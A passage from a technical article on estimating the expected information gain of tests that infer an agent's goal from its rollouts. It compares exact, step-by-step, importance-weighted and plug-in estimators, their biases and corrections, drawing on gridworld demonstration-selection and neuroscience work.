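The probabilities of the starting state and of the environment's response to each action don't depend on the goal. They appear in the numerator of the log ratio and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel, as Bajgar and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Only the action probabilities are left:

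$$\frac{p(\tau \mid g,d)}{p(\tau \mid d)} = \frac{L_g(\tau)}{\sum_{g'} p(g')\,L_{g'}(\tau)}, \qquad L_g(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The tester therefore needs a working simulator, but doesn't need to know the probabilities of its random events. For example, an enemy that moves at random in a video game makes rollouts more varied but no harder to score.

The environment's probabilities cancel only if the tester records the actions as well as the states. In the gridworlds that Bajgar and colleagues used in 2025, a random action replaces the intended one with probability 0.1. A tester who saw only the agent's movements would have to sum over the actions that could have caused each movement, and the environment's probabilities would no longer cancel.

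### Exact sums over goals or outcomes

With $K$ listed goals, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Run $n$ rollouts with each goal's policy.
2. Compute $L_g(\tau)$ for every rollout under all $K$ policies.
3. Use Bayes' rule to get $w_g(\tau)$, the updated probability of each goal after that rollout.
4. Average $\log\big(w_g(\tau)/p(g)\big)$ over the rollouts that goal $g$ produced, then average over goals, weighting each by its prior probability.

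This estimate is unbiased even with one rollout per goal. If each rollout had 20 steps, the study of 10 goals, 200 tests and 100,000 rollouts would need 20 million action probabilities. In a gridworld, these are quick table look-ups. If each policy is a neural network, scoring a rollout takes about ten times as many network evaluations as choosing its actions.

Scoring every goal also removes the extreme values described in the last section, because the sum in the denominator always includes the goal that produced the rollout. The log ratio therefore can't exceed $-\log p(g)$. The 20-step path that could add 92 nats to a nested estimate now adds at most 2.303 nats.

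The tester can also reduce the noise at no extra cost. Step 4 uses only the goal that happened to produce the rollout, although other goals could have produced the same one. Averaging over all of them in proportion to their updated probabilities gives

$$\sum_g w_g(\tau)\log\frac{w_g(\tau)}{p(g)},$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated beliefs from the prior. It has the same average as the log ratio, its variance is never larger, and it is never negative. In test A the log ratio is 0.588 or −1.609, but this divergence is 0.368 for both outcomes, so one rollout gives the exact EIG. (That is a result of test A's symmetry. In most tests the divergence still varies between rollouts.)

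For a continuous space of goals and an outcome with $C$ possible values, the estimator from Rainforth and colleagues sums over outcomes instead. With $N$ goals $g_n$ drawn from the prior, it is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(y_c \mid g_n,d)\log p(y_c \mid g_n,d) - \sum_{c=1}^{C}\bar p_c \log \bar p_c, \qquad \bar p_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y_c \mid g_n,d).$$

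The estimator's mean squared error falls as $1/N$ when the number of possible outcomes, $C$, is fixed. In the psychology experiment $C was only 2, but for whole 20-step trajectories with four actions per step it would be $4^{20}$, or about a trillion.

If the candidate goals and possible outcomes are few enough, the tester can sum over both without sampling. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues did this for a million candidate reward functions in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). Their method asks a designer to choose among a few reward functions and infers the designer's true aim from the answer. Since there are only a few possible answers, the EIG of each question is an exact sum. They limited the candidates to a finite set so that sampling error wouldn't affect their results.

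The exact sum is manageable for a coarse summary of a trajectory. For example, to find the probability that an agent takes the coin on a 100-square board within 20 steps, the tester can track the probability that the agent is on each square, with and without the coin, instead of listing a trillion action sequences. With four actions, updating those 200 probabilities over 20 steps takes about 16,000 multiplications per goal. This shortcut doesn't extend to the EIG of the whole trajectory, because the tester's beliefs depend on the route and not just on the current square.

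### Scoring one step at a time

We can also split a trajectory's EIG into contributions from its separate steps. Let $h_t$ be everything the tester has seen up to and including state $s_t$, and let $w_g(h_t)$ be the probability of goal $g$ at that point. The tester's prediction for the next action is then a mixture of the policies:

$$m_t(a) = \sum_g w_g(h_t)\,\pi_g(a \mid s_t).$$

By the chain rule of probability, the denominator $\sum_{g'} p(g')L_{g'}(\tau)$ equals the product of $m_t(a_t)$ over all the steps. The log ratio is therefore a sum of terms $\log\big(\pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)/m_t(a_t)\big)$. Averaging each term over the action that goal $g$'s policy might take gives

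$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{g,\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_g(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\big\|\,m_t\big)\right].$$

The environment's responses contribute nothing, since they are equally likely under every goal once the state and action are known.

Each divergence is a short sum over the available actions, so the tester can calculate it exactly. The tester still needs the rollout to determine which states the agent visits, but the action sampled at a step no longer affects that step's own term. The tester can also average the divergences over goals, weighted by $w_g(h_t)$, which gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the policies at that step.

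A run with two decisions, each with test A's probabilities, has an EIG of 0.514 nats, of which 0.368 comes from the first decision and 0.146 from the second. The table compares four unbiased ways to score a rollout of this test.

| Score for one rollout | Possible values (nats) | Standard deviation | Rollouts for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio for the whole trajectory | 0.681, 0, −3.714 | 0.499 | 2,488 |
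| Step-by-step divergence for the goal that produced it | 0.393, 1.606 | 0.364 | 1,324 |
| Divergence of the final beliefs from the prior | 0.627, 0 | 0.241 | 581 |
| Step-by-step divergence averaged over goals | 0.514 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is perfect only because the test is so symmetric, but the differences between the other rows are substantial as well.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, used the step-by-step method to measure how far a film-review model's distribution over texts had moved after training for positive reviews. At each step, they summed over every possible next token (word fragment) instead of scoring only the sampled one. This reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 around an average of 6.76 nats, roughly the same effect as doubling the number of samples. The extra computation was small because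 a language model already produces all those probabilities when it picks a token.

The step-by-step variance can be higher than the whole-trajectory variance, although Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that it never is. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.5 whatever its goal, and otherwise goes up if it has goal 1 or down if it has goal 2. If it goes left, it makes the same choice between up and down at its second step. Every trajectory then identifies the goal, so the whole-trajectory log ratio is always 0.693. The step-by-step score is 1.040 for agents that go left first and 0.347 for the rest, so its average is correct but its variance is above zero.

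*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) explains how replacing random quantities with their conditional averages can increase an estimate's variance. The replacement never increases the variance of a single quantity. But when an estimate is a sum over steps, the random parts of different steps may cancel each other, and averaging each step separately can remove that cancellation. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the plain estimator of an agent's expected reward had a variance of 0.230, while the supposedly better estimators had variances of 0.269 and 0.320.

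A tester can compute both kinds of score from the same rollouts and use a few pilot rollouts to see which varies less. The two scores have the same expected value, so any fixed weighted average of them is also unbiased, and the tester can use the pilot rollouts to choose the weights.

Scoring whole transcripts can overstate how much an observer would learn from the moves of a language model agent that reasons before it acts. The agent's move probabilities can't be read directly, but the probability of its whole transcript can, token by token. Scoring transcripts gives the EIG of seeing the reasoning and the moves together, which is at least as high as the EIG of the moves alone. A simulated agent whose prompt states its goal will probably write that goal down. Every test would then score close to the maximum, including tests where the moves reveal nothing about the goal.

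### The average of products is not the product of averages

Averaging the goals' action probabilities at each step and then multiplying the averages along the trajectory gives the wrong overall probability, as the two-decision run shows.

| Actions taken | Probability under goal 1 | Probability under goal 2 | Average of products (correct) | Product of averages (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
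| 1, 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2, 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2, 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

An agent keeps the same goal throughout a run, so its two actions usually match. The product of averages describes an agent that picks a new goal before every action. The chain-rule formula also multiplies averages, but it updates their weights after each action. Once the agent has taken action 1, goal 1 has probability 0.9, so the next action is also 1 with probability 0.82. Multiplying this by 0.5, the probability that the first action is 1, gives the correct 0.41.

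The wrong denominator gives an EIG of 0.736 nats instead of 0.514. That is twice test A's EIG and exceeds the maximum of 0.693 for two goals. More rollouts won't fix this, since every rollout is scored wrongly. The error also grows with the length of the run, because each step adds another 0.368 nats even after the goal is obvious.

The product of averages can rank two tests in the wrong order. A run of two decisions with test A's probabilities has an EIG of 0.514 nats, compared with 0.445 for a run of nine decisions with test B's. The product of averages is 0.736 for A and 0.741 for B, so a tester using it would choose B, the worse test.

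### Grouped goals and the jail state

PAC-EIG, a score that Bajgar and colleagues proposed in 2025, contains a version of this error. They want to choose the starting state from which to request a human demonstration, so that an apprentice policy learns to perform reliably. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the policy loses only a little reward.) They therefore measure information about the apprentice's mistakes rather than about the reward function itself.

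The PAC-EIG method starts with a sample of plausible $Q$ functions. For each one, it compares the apprentice's action with every alternative in every state, and labels the action correct, approximately correct or not correct according to how much reward the action loses. $Q$ functions with the same labels in every state form a group. PAC-EIG is the information a demonstration is expected to give about which group is the right one.

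Computing the score requires the probability of a trajectory given a group. Bajgar and colleagues average the action probabilities over the $Q$ functions in the group, then multiply the averages along the trajectory. The correct calculation multiplies the action probabilities along the trajectory for each $Q$ function, then averages the products over the group. The formula for small state spaces, in an appendix to the journal version of their paper, uses this order.

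Here the wrong product is in the numerator, so the score is too low on average if the denominator is right. If both goals in the two-decision example belong to the same group, the true information about the group is zero because there is only one, but the score is −0.222 nats.

The error probably did little damage in their experiments. Many of these asked the demonstrator for a single action, which leaves only one factor and so no product to get wrong. In the others, most groups may have held only one $Q$ function, because the 8×8 gridworld has 64 states and five actions, which gives 256 labels for any apprentice policy, while the sample had only about 250 $Q$ functions. But if each group held one $Q$ function, information about the group would be the same as information about which sampled $Q$ function is right, and PAC-EIG would become a score for learning the reward. That may partly explain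 why the plain version of PAC-EIG did about as well as the reward-based score on the 10×10 board.

Bajgar and colleagues tested their scores on three kinds of gridworld, with 16 random instances of each. The agent could stay in place or move in four directions.

- The first was a 6×6 board with a goal worth 100, path squares worth −1, a jail square, and three types of obstacle with unknown rewards between −100 and 0.
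- The second was an 8×8 board with a random reward in each square and a fairly erratic demonstrator ($\beta = 2$).
- The third was a 10×10 board with random rewards, a more reliable demonstrator ($\beta = 4$), and only two possible starting squares.

On the 6×6 board, both EIG scores led to an optimal apprentice policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 instances. On the 8×8 board, they beat the earlier methods except for one, which ranks states by how much reward the apprentice might be losing and performed about as well. On the 10×10 board, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to the states the apprentice visits reached zero regret (no lost reward) by the 50th demonstration. The reward-based score yielded more information about the rewards there but produced a worse apprentice.

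Computing the scores took a negligible share of the running time. Sampling the plausible reward functions before each choice took between five seconds and five minutes.

The action-entropy score, the earlier method that sent every demonstration to jail, also failed on the 6×6 board. Each step in jail adds $\ln 5$, or 1.609 nats, to the score because all five actions are equally likely. Bajgar and colleagues had to cut these runs off at 15 steps in their 2024 experiments, so a jail run scores 24.1 nats even though its EIG is zero.

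Unlike the EIG, the action-entropy score does not subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions. Mindermann and colleagues warn that the same omission, when used to choose questions for a designer, favours questions that people answer at random.

A jail is an extreme case, but near-ties between actions are common. On the 8×8 board, the action-entropy score worked at first but made little progress after about 50 demonstrations. Unpredictable actions are often a sign of unknown rewards early on, but most of the unpredictability that remains later comes from the demonstrator's own randomness.

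Subtracting the missing entropy at each step wouldn't fully correct the score. According to the journal version, adding separate scores for each state ignores the correlation between states, and the problem is worse when a trajectory visits the same state twice. In the two-decision example, adding the two one-step EIGs without updating the beliefs gives 0.736 nats again.

Bajgar and colleagues prove that as long as no apprentice policy is good enough, some state offers at least a certain amount of information. With the settings of the 10×10 board and a 10% allowed chance of failure, their formula gives about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ nats. They don't claim this bound is tight, and the real gains were presumably far larger. Still, no practical number of rollouts could distinguish such a small EIG from zero, so the guarantee is useful only with exact scores. The exact score over a sample of $Q$ functions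 is easy to compute for single actions but not for long trajectories.

### Reusing one goal's rollouts for another

When the simulator is slow, a tester might want to run rollouts for one goal and reuse them for the others. *Likelihood-ratio weighting* makes this possible in principle. To estimate an average for goal 2 from goal 1's rollouts, the tester multiplies each rollout's value by

$$\frac{L_2(\tau)}{L_1(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_2(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

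The estimate is unbiased if goal 1's policy can produce every trajectory that goal 2's policy can. On long runs, the estimate is useless unless the two policies are very similar.

Suppose that at every step goal 1's policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and goal 2's policy swaps them, as in test B. Each step multiplies the weight by 3/7 with probability 0.7 and by 7/3 with probability 0.3. The average factor is 1, as it should be, but the average squared factor is

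$$0.7\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^2 + 0.3\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^2 \approx 1.76.$$

After 20 steps the average squared weight is $1.76^{20}$, or about 80,000. Estimating the average weight to within 10% would take around eight million rollouts, even though the tester already knows it is 1. With test A's probabilities, the average squared weight grows 8.1-fold per step and passes 35,000 after five steps.

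A small sample can fail to reveal the problem. Under goal 2, 89% of runs contain at least 12 of the actions that goal 1 disfavours, and those runs carry 89% of the total weight. Only about 0.5% of goal 1's rollouts contain that many. A batch of 50 has a 77% chance of including no such rollouts, in which case the weighted average is usually far too low and the tester can't detect the error from the batch.

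*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. In it, Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the variance of whole-trajectory weighting grows exponentially with the length of the run. Amini and colleagues tested a popular estimator that includes the raw likelihood ratio on language models and found large errors. Its standard deviation was 2.54, compared with 0.16 for the plain average, and its mean was 6.28 instead of 6.76. They attribute the high variance to rare texts with enormous ratios, and the shift in the mean to numerical instability.

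*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* compares how often two policies visit each state, which avoids multiplying ratios along the trajectory. This works for average reward because each reward depends only on the current state and action. The method doesn't carry over directly to EIG, because the information from an action also depends on what the tester already believes, and hence on the whole history.

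Rollouts can safely be shared across goals when every goal has contributed to the pool. If each of $K$ equally likely goals supplies the same number of rollouts, the correct weight on rollout $\tau$ when estimating for goal $g$ is $L_g(\tau)$ divided by the average of all $K$ likelihoods. This weight equals $K$ times the posterior probability of $g$ given $\tau$, so it cannot exceed $K$, however long the rollout. Averaging the divergence of the posterior from the prior over the pool already applies these weights implicitly.

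A tester can also reuse the rollouts when the prior changes. If observing the real agent moves the beliefs from even odds to 0.9 and 0.1, the old rollouts are still valid samples from each goal's policy. The tester only has to recompute the denominators with the new probabilities and reweight the goals in the final average.

Direct reweighting works between policies that are nearly the same. If the probabilities shift from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.65 and 0.35, the average squared weight after 20 steps is only about 1.27. This could save rollouts in a continuous space of rewards, where neighbouring goals often have similar policies. But a tester usually chooses a test to separate goals whose policies differ.

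## Counting outcomes when action probabilities cannot be computed

The estimators so far all require the tester to compute the policy's action probabilities. A tester who can only run the policy can instead count how often each outcome occurs under each goal and treat those frequencies as the true probabilities. This estimate is simple but too high on average, especially for tests with many possible outcomes.

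### When a policy can only be sampled

Some agents keep their probabilities private. A company may offer a model through an interface that returns only the chosen action.

For a language model agent that reasons before it moves, the obstacle is the sum over every chain of reasoning $r$ it might write:

$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \sum_r p_g(r \mid s)\,p_g(a \mid s, r).$$

Sampling reasoning chains gives an unbiased estimate of the sum. Since the written reasoning nearly always determines the move, this amounts to counting how often each move occurs in the samples, as Arghal and colleagues did.

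Scoring trajectories with action probabilities estimated from samples is risky. An action with a probability of 0.05 has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten samples. If it doesn't appear, its estimated probability is zero, and so is the estimated likelihood of any trajectory that contains it. If the agent can see its earlier reasoning, its next action depends on more than the current state, so the sum over possible reasoning has to cover the whole run.

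A third case is a readable policy with an outcome that summarises the run, such as whether the agent took the coin. Here the tester can do better than counting. With equally likely goals and $n$ rollouts for each, pool all the rollouts and compute the updated beliefs $w(\tau)$ after each one, as in trajectory scoring. Then average the beliefs over the rollouts that share a summary $c$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) \approx H[p(g)] - \sum_c \hat p(c)\,H[\bar w(c)],$$

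where $\hat p(c)$ is the share of rollouts with summary $c$ and $\bar w(c)$ is their average belief. If the goals lead to identical policies in a test, every rollout leaves the beliefs at the prior and the estimate is exactly zero. Counting almost never gives zero for such a test.

### The plug-in estimate

For an agent that the tester can only sample, the *plug-in estimate* takes three steps:

1. Run $n$ rollouts with each goal's policy.
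2. Count the outcomes in a table with a row for each of the $K$ goals and a column for each of the $C$ outcomes.
3. Divide each row by $n$ to get frequencies $\hat p_k$, and compute the EIG as if they were the true probabilities:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(d) = H\Big[\sum_k \pi_k \hat p_k\Big] - \sum_k \pi_k H[\hat p_k].$$

Here is a possible table for test C, in which both goals give each of ten outcomes a probability of 0.1.

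| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Goal 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The plug-in estimate is 0.251 nats, although the true EIG is zero. The two rows differ only by chance, but the formula counts every difference as an effect of the goal. Outcomes 2, 7, 8 and 10 each occurred once, so each appears to identify the goal that produced it. Each adds $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\log 2 = 0.035$ nats, and together they make up more than half of the estimate.

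In the extreme case, every rollout has a different outcome. This usually happens when a tester records long trajectories of an erratic agent. Each outcome then seems to identify its goal, so the estimate equals its maximum, $\log K$, whether or not the goal affects anything.

### The size of the bias

The leading bias follows from the bias of an entropy estimate. The function $-x\log x$ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality an entropy computed from frequencies is too low on average. A second-order expansion, like the one for nested Monte Carlo, gives a bias of $-(C-1)/(2N)$ for $N$ samples and $C$ possible outcomes.

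Each goal's entropy comes from $n$ rollouts and has a bias of $-(C-1)/(2n)$. If the outcome doesn't depend on the goal, the blended prediction is in effect based on all $Kn$ rollouts, so its bias is only $-(C-1)/(2Kn)$. The plug-in estimate subtracts the first entropy from the second, which leaves

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{C-1}{2n} - \frac{C-1}{2Kn} = \frac{(K-1)(C-1)}{2Kn}.$$

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the same expression from three entropy biases. The expression doesn't include the outcomes' probabilities, so a rare outcome adds about as much bias as a common one if it is common enough to turn up several times. With 10 goals, 20 outcomes and 50 rollouts per goal, the bias is about 0.171 nats, more than twice test B's true EIG.

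If the goals do predict different outcomes, the bias depends on the probabilities too. For a fixed number of rollouts per goal, a formula in Panzeri and Treves (1996), *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, is equivalent to

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{2n}\left[\sum_k \pi_k (C_k - 1) - \sum_c \sum_k \frac{\pi_k^2\,p_k(c)\,(1-p_k(c))}{p(c)}\right]$$

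when the goals are equally likely. $C_k$ is the number of outcomes that goal $k$ can produce, and $p(c)$ is the blended probability of outcome $c$. The table compares this formula with the average plug-in estimate, which we can calculate exactly for tests this simple.

| Test | True EIG (nats) | Leading bias | Average estimate, $n = 10$ | Average estimate, $n = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.368 | $0.41/n$ | 0.417 | 0.377 |
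| B | 0.082 | $0.29/n$ | 0.115 | 0.088 |
| C | 0 | $2.25/n$ | 0.273 | 0.049 |

At $n = 10$ the formula's prediction for test C, 0.225 nats, is somewhat too low, and the worthless test already scores higher than test B.

As with nested Monte Carlo, averaging repeated estimates doesn't remove the bias. Ten separate estimates of test C, each with ten rollouts per goal, still average 0.273 nats, whereas pooling the same rollouts into one table lowers the expected estimate to 0.023 nats.

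Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, corrects a common claim that plug-in estimates of information are always biased upward. Exceptions arise when the number of samples from each goal is random. If the tester fixes the number of rollouts for each goal and weights the goals by the prior, the EIG is a convex function of the predictions, so by Jensen's inequality the bias cannot be negative.

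Neuroscientists have studied this problem for decades, because they estimate how much a neuron's response reveals about a stimulus from a limited number of trials. Here, the stimulus corresponds to a goal and the response to an outcome. In *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) write that the crucial ratio is the number of trials per stimulus divided by the number of possible responses. In their simulations with 256 possible responses, the bias became negligible at about 8,192 trials per stimulus, or 32 per possible response. They also warn that a more detailed description of the response has more possible values and therefore more bias, so the extra detail can look informative when it isn't. In the same way, recording an agent's whole path can seem to reveal more about its goal than recording only whether it took the coin, even when it doesn't.

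### The noise

When the outcome is independent of the goal, the plug-in estimate has a known approximate distribution. Multiplied by $2Kn$, it follows a chi-square distribution with $(K-1)(C-1)$ degrees of freedom, a case of a general result called Wilks' theorem. The mean of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, which gives the bias formula again, as Bâ points out. Its variance is twice that number, so the standard deviation of the estimate is

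$$\frac{\sqrt{2(K-1)(C-1)}}{2Kn}.$$

For test C with 50 rollouts per goal, the estimates have a mean of 0.045 nats and a standard deviation of 0.021 nats, and about one in twenty exceeds 0.085 nats. The approximation is rougher at $n = 10$, where each cell of the table has an expected count of only 1.

If the outcome depends on the goal, the noise shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. At $n = 50$, the standard deviation is about 0.066 nats for test A and 0.039 for test B. Low noise therefore doesn't mean an estimate is reliable, since the worthless test, whose outcome does not depend on the goal, has the least noise and the most bias.

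### Subtracting the leading bias

The *Miller–Madow correction* adds $(C-1)/(2N)$ to each entropy, which cancels its leading-order bias. It assumes that every outcome has had a fair chance to appear several times and that the tester knows how many outcomes are possible. For test C at $n = 10$, it lowers the average estimate from 0.273 to 0.048 nats if the tester uses the true number of outcomes, ten. Testers often count only the outcomes they observed. Ten rollouts of test C show about 6.5 of the ten outcomes on average, so using the observed count makes the correction too small, and the average estimate falls only to 0.192 nats.

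The opposite mistake is to count outcomes that a goal can never produce, which makes the correction too large. Panzeri and Treves estimate the number of reachable outcomes for each stimulus with a simple Bayesian procedure. They tested it on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 response categories. The raw estimate needed about 256 trials per stimulus to bring the bias down to a few per cent of the information, and their correction reached the same precision with about 16. (*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same correction to mutual information in language models.)

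With a fixed number of rollouts per goal, the usual bias correction for information, $(K-1)(C-1)/(2Kn)$, is also too small when outcome probabilities differ between goals. For test A, it removes $0.25/n$ of a $0.41/n$ bias. Using the observed frequencies in the longer formula above removes most of the remaining bias.

### The jackknife

The *jackknife* estimates the bias by leaving out one sample at a time. If $\hat H$ is the entropy from all $N$ samples and $\hat H_{-j}$ is the entropy without sample $j$, the corrected value is

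$$\hat H_{\mathrm{JK}} = N\hat H - \frac{N-1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat H_{-j}.$$

A bias of the form $b/N$ cancels exactly, because $N \cdot b/N$ and $(N-1)\cdot b/(N-1)$ both equal $b$, so the tester doesn't need to know how many outcomes are possible. In test C at $n = 10$, applying the jackknife to each entropy leaves an average estimate of 0.066 nats, about a quarter of the original bias.

Neither correction removes much of the bias when possible outcomes far outnumber samples. Paninski shows that in this case Miller–Madow adds only about half a nat to the estimate and the jackknife about one. Suppose we draw 100 samples from 10,000 equally likely outcomes. The true entropy is 9.21 nats, but the plug-in estimate can't exceed $\log 100 = 4.61$. Miller–Madow raises it to about 5.1 and the jackknife to about 5.6.

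Paninski therefore designed the "best upper bounds" estimator, which minimises a bound on the worst possible error. In one comparison with 200 outcomes and 50 samples, its largest error over a family of distributions was about half the jackknife's and a fifth of the plug-in estimate's.

### Bayesian entropy estimators

A Bayesian estimator starts with a prior over the unknown outcome probabilities and averages the entropy over the distributions that fit the counts. The prior is usually Dirichlet, which in effect adds $\beta$ imaginary observations to every outcome. *Entropy and information in neural spike trains* traces the bias to this prior. The plug-in estimate is the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, and $\beta = 1$ treats all distributions as equally plausible.

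A prior that treats all distributions as equally plausible still amounts to a confident guess about the entropy. With 1,000 possible outcomes and $\beta = 1$, the entropy has a prior mean of 6.49 nats and a standard deviation of 0.02, so a small number of rollouts will hardly change the estimate.

The *Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator* (NSB) averages over many values of $\beta$, with weights chosen to make the prior on the entropy itself roughly flat. It doesn't need every outcome to occur many times, and it gives an error bar. Ince and colleagues compared corrections on eight simulated neurons responding to 13 stimuli. All the corrections generally improved on the plug-in estimate, and NSB was especially effective. However, NSB is harder to implement because it requires numerical integration.

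NSB still depends on some outcomes repeating, because repeats are the only evidence in the counts about how many outcomes there are. It also estimates entropy, and small relative errors in two large entropies can produce a large error in their difference. Ince and colleagues therefore recommend checking any correction on information as well as entropy.

### Shuffling the goal labels

A tester can also estimate the bias by pooling the outcomes from all goals, reassigning them to goals at random, and computing the plug-in estimate again. The true EIG is zero after shuffling, so the tester averages the plug-in estimates over many shuffles and subtracts that average from the original estimate.

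Subtracting the shuffled average removes all of the bias on average in test C, because the goals there are interchangeable. In test A at $n = 10$, it removes about 0.027 of the 0.049 nats of bias. It can also subtract far too much. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and each of two goals leads to its own five with equal probability. The plug-in estimate is always 0.693 nats, the correct value. The shuffled tables average about 0.28 nats, because shuffling lets each goal produce any of the ten outcomes. Subtracting that average would lower the score of a perfect test to 0.41 nats.

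Panzeri and Treves identified this failure and restricted the method to cases where every goal can produce every outcome. In their test with 16 stimuli, the method needed about 100 trials per stimulus to match their own correction with 16 trials per stimulus. Shuffling seems more useful as a warning. If the shuffled tables score nearly as high as the real one, the table contains little evidence that the goal affects the outcome.

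Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, recommend a different method with a similar name, "shuffling", which leaves the stimulus labels alone. It applies to responses with several parts, such as the activity of eight neurons, and mixes the parts between trials of the same stimulus. It then adds and subtracts entropies that would cancel with unlimited data. With limited data, their biases offset much of the bias in the original estimate. Combined with another correction, the method gave unbiased estimates even when the number of trials per stimulus only equaled the number of possible responses.

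For an agent, the parts could be the choices it makes at successive junctions. Ince and colleagues note that the procedure works well when the parts are weakly correlated. An agent's successive choices are often strongly correlated, because each choice determines where the agent is when it makes the next one, so the procedure may not work as well for agents.

### When corrections fail without warning

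*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares corrections on real count tables. The tables show each example's class and which region of a neural network's input space it falls into. Here, regions stand in for outcomes and classes for goals. The paper groups 138 cases by *occupancy*, the number of distinct regions observed divided by the number of examples.

Below an occupancy of 0.05, every correction was small compared with the variation between training runs. Above 0.3, the Miller–Madow estimate averaged −1.15 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so users can at least tell that this estimate is wrong. Three more complex corrections gave plausible values at every occupancy. Above 0.9, however, they stayed within 0.07 bits of the maximum, as the plug-in estimate did, because they corrected two nearly identical entropies by nearly the same amount. The plug-in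 estimate also varied least between training runs at the occupancies where it was most biased.

A tester can compute the occupancy of an outcome table in the same way. Test C at $n = 10$ typically produces about nine distinct outcomes in 20 rollouts, an occupancy of 0.44. Reducing the occupancy below 0.05 would require more than 100 rollouts per goal.

If the tester only wants to know whether a test carries any information, the uncorrected estimate is better. Ince and colleagues explain that corrections add variance and so make a real effect harder to detect. The tester can compare the uncorrected estimate with the chi-square distribution or with shuffled tables. But the tester must use a correction when ranking tests with different numbers of outcomes.

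### How many rollouts any estimator needs

Better formulas can reduce the number of rollouts needed, but only by a limited amount. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) considers two variables with $S$ possible values each. In the worst case, the plug-in estimate needs a number of samples proportional to $S^2$, the number of cells in the table, and the best possible estimator needs a number proportional to $S^2/\ln S$.

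To reach this limit, their estimator uses a bias-corrected plug-in formula for common outcomes. For rare ones, it replaces $-x\log x$, which is very steep near zero, with a polynomial that can be estimated from the counts without bias. In an experiment on learning which of seven variables, each with 200 possible values, were directly linked, the new estimator recovered the links perfectly from about 5,000 samples. The plug-in version failed completely until it had about 25,000.

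A short list of goals makes the table long and narrow, so the corresponding result for a single entropy is a better guide. The best estimator needs on the order of $C/\ln C$ samples, and the plug-in estimate needs on the order of $C$. These are growth rates, not exact numbers, but they are enough to rule out counting whole trajectories. With four actions and 20 steps, $C/\ln C$ is about 40 billion rollouts per goal. That is the worst case, and far fewer rollouts would be needed for an agent that nearly always follows one of a few paths.

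Detecting information takes fewer samples than measuring it. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) work out how many samples are necessary and sufficient to tell whether mutual information is zero or at least $\varepsilon$. For a fixed number of goals and many outcomes, the required sample size grows no faster than $C^{3/4}/\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. A tester could use such a check to discard uninformative tests before running the rollouts needed for accurate scores.

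### Merging outcomes

The most dependable way to reduce the bias is to merge outcomes, which lowers $C$. Merging never adds information, so the merged EIG is a lower bound on the original. Paninski uses this fact, known as the data processing inequality, to justify grouping neural responses.

Suppose an agent can finish on any of ten squares in a row. Under goal 1, the probabilities are 0.18 for each of the first three squares, 0.08 for each of the next two, and 0.06 for each of the last five. Goal 2 reverses the order. The true EIG is 0.097 nats. If the tester records only which half of the row the agent finishes in, the probabilities under goal 1 become 0.7 and 0.3, and the test becomes the same as test B.

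| Recorded outcome | True EIG (nats) | Leading bias | Expected estimate, $n = 50$ | Expected estimate, $n = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten squares | 0.097 | $2.30/n$ | 0.143 | 0.102 |
| Two halves | 0.082 | $0.29/n$ | 0.088 | 0.083 |

At $n = 50$, the merged estimate is 0.009 below the full EIG of 0.097, and the unmerged estimate is 0.046 above it. At $n = 500$, the unmerged estimate is more accurate. The two errors are equal in size at about 175 rollouts per goal.

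The tester has to choose the grouping before seeing the counts, because a grouping chosen to fit them can inflate the estimate. In the table for test C above, we could put outcomes 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 in one group because goal 1 produced each of them at least as often as goal 2 did. The merged counts are 8 and 2 for goal 1 and 3 and 7 for goal 2, which gives an estimate of 0.133 nats. A grouping fixed in advance would have a bias of only about 0.025 nats. The tester can use pilot rollouts to choose a grouping if they then discard those rollouts and count outcomes in new ones.

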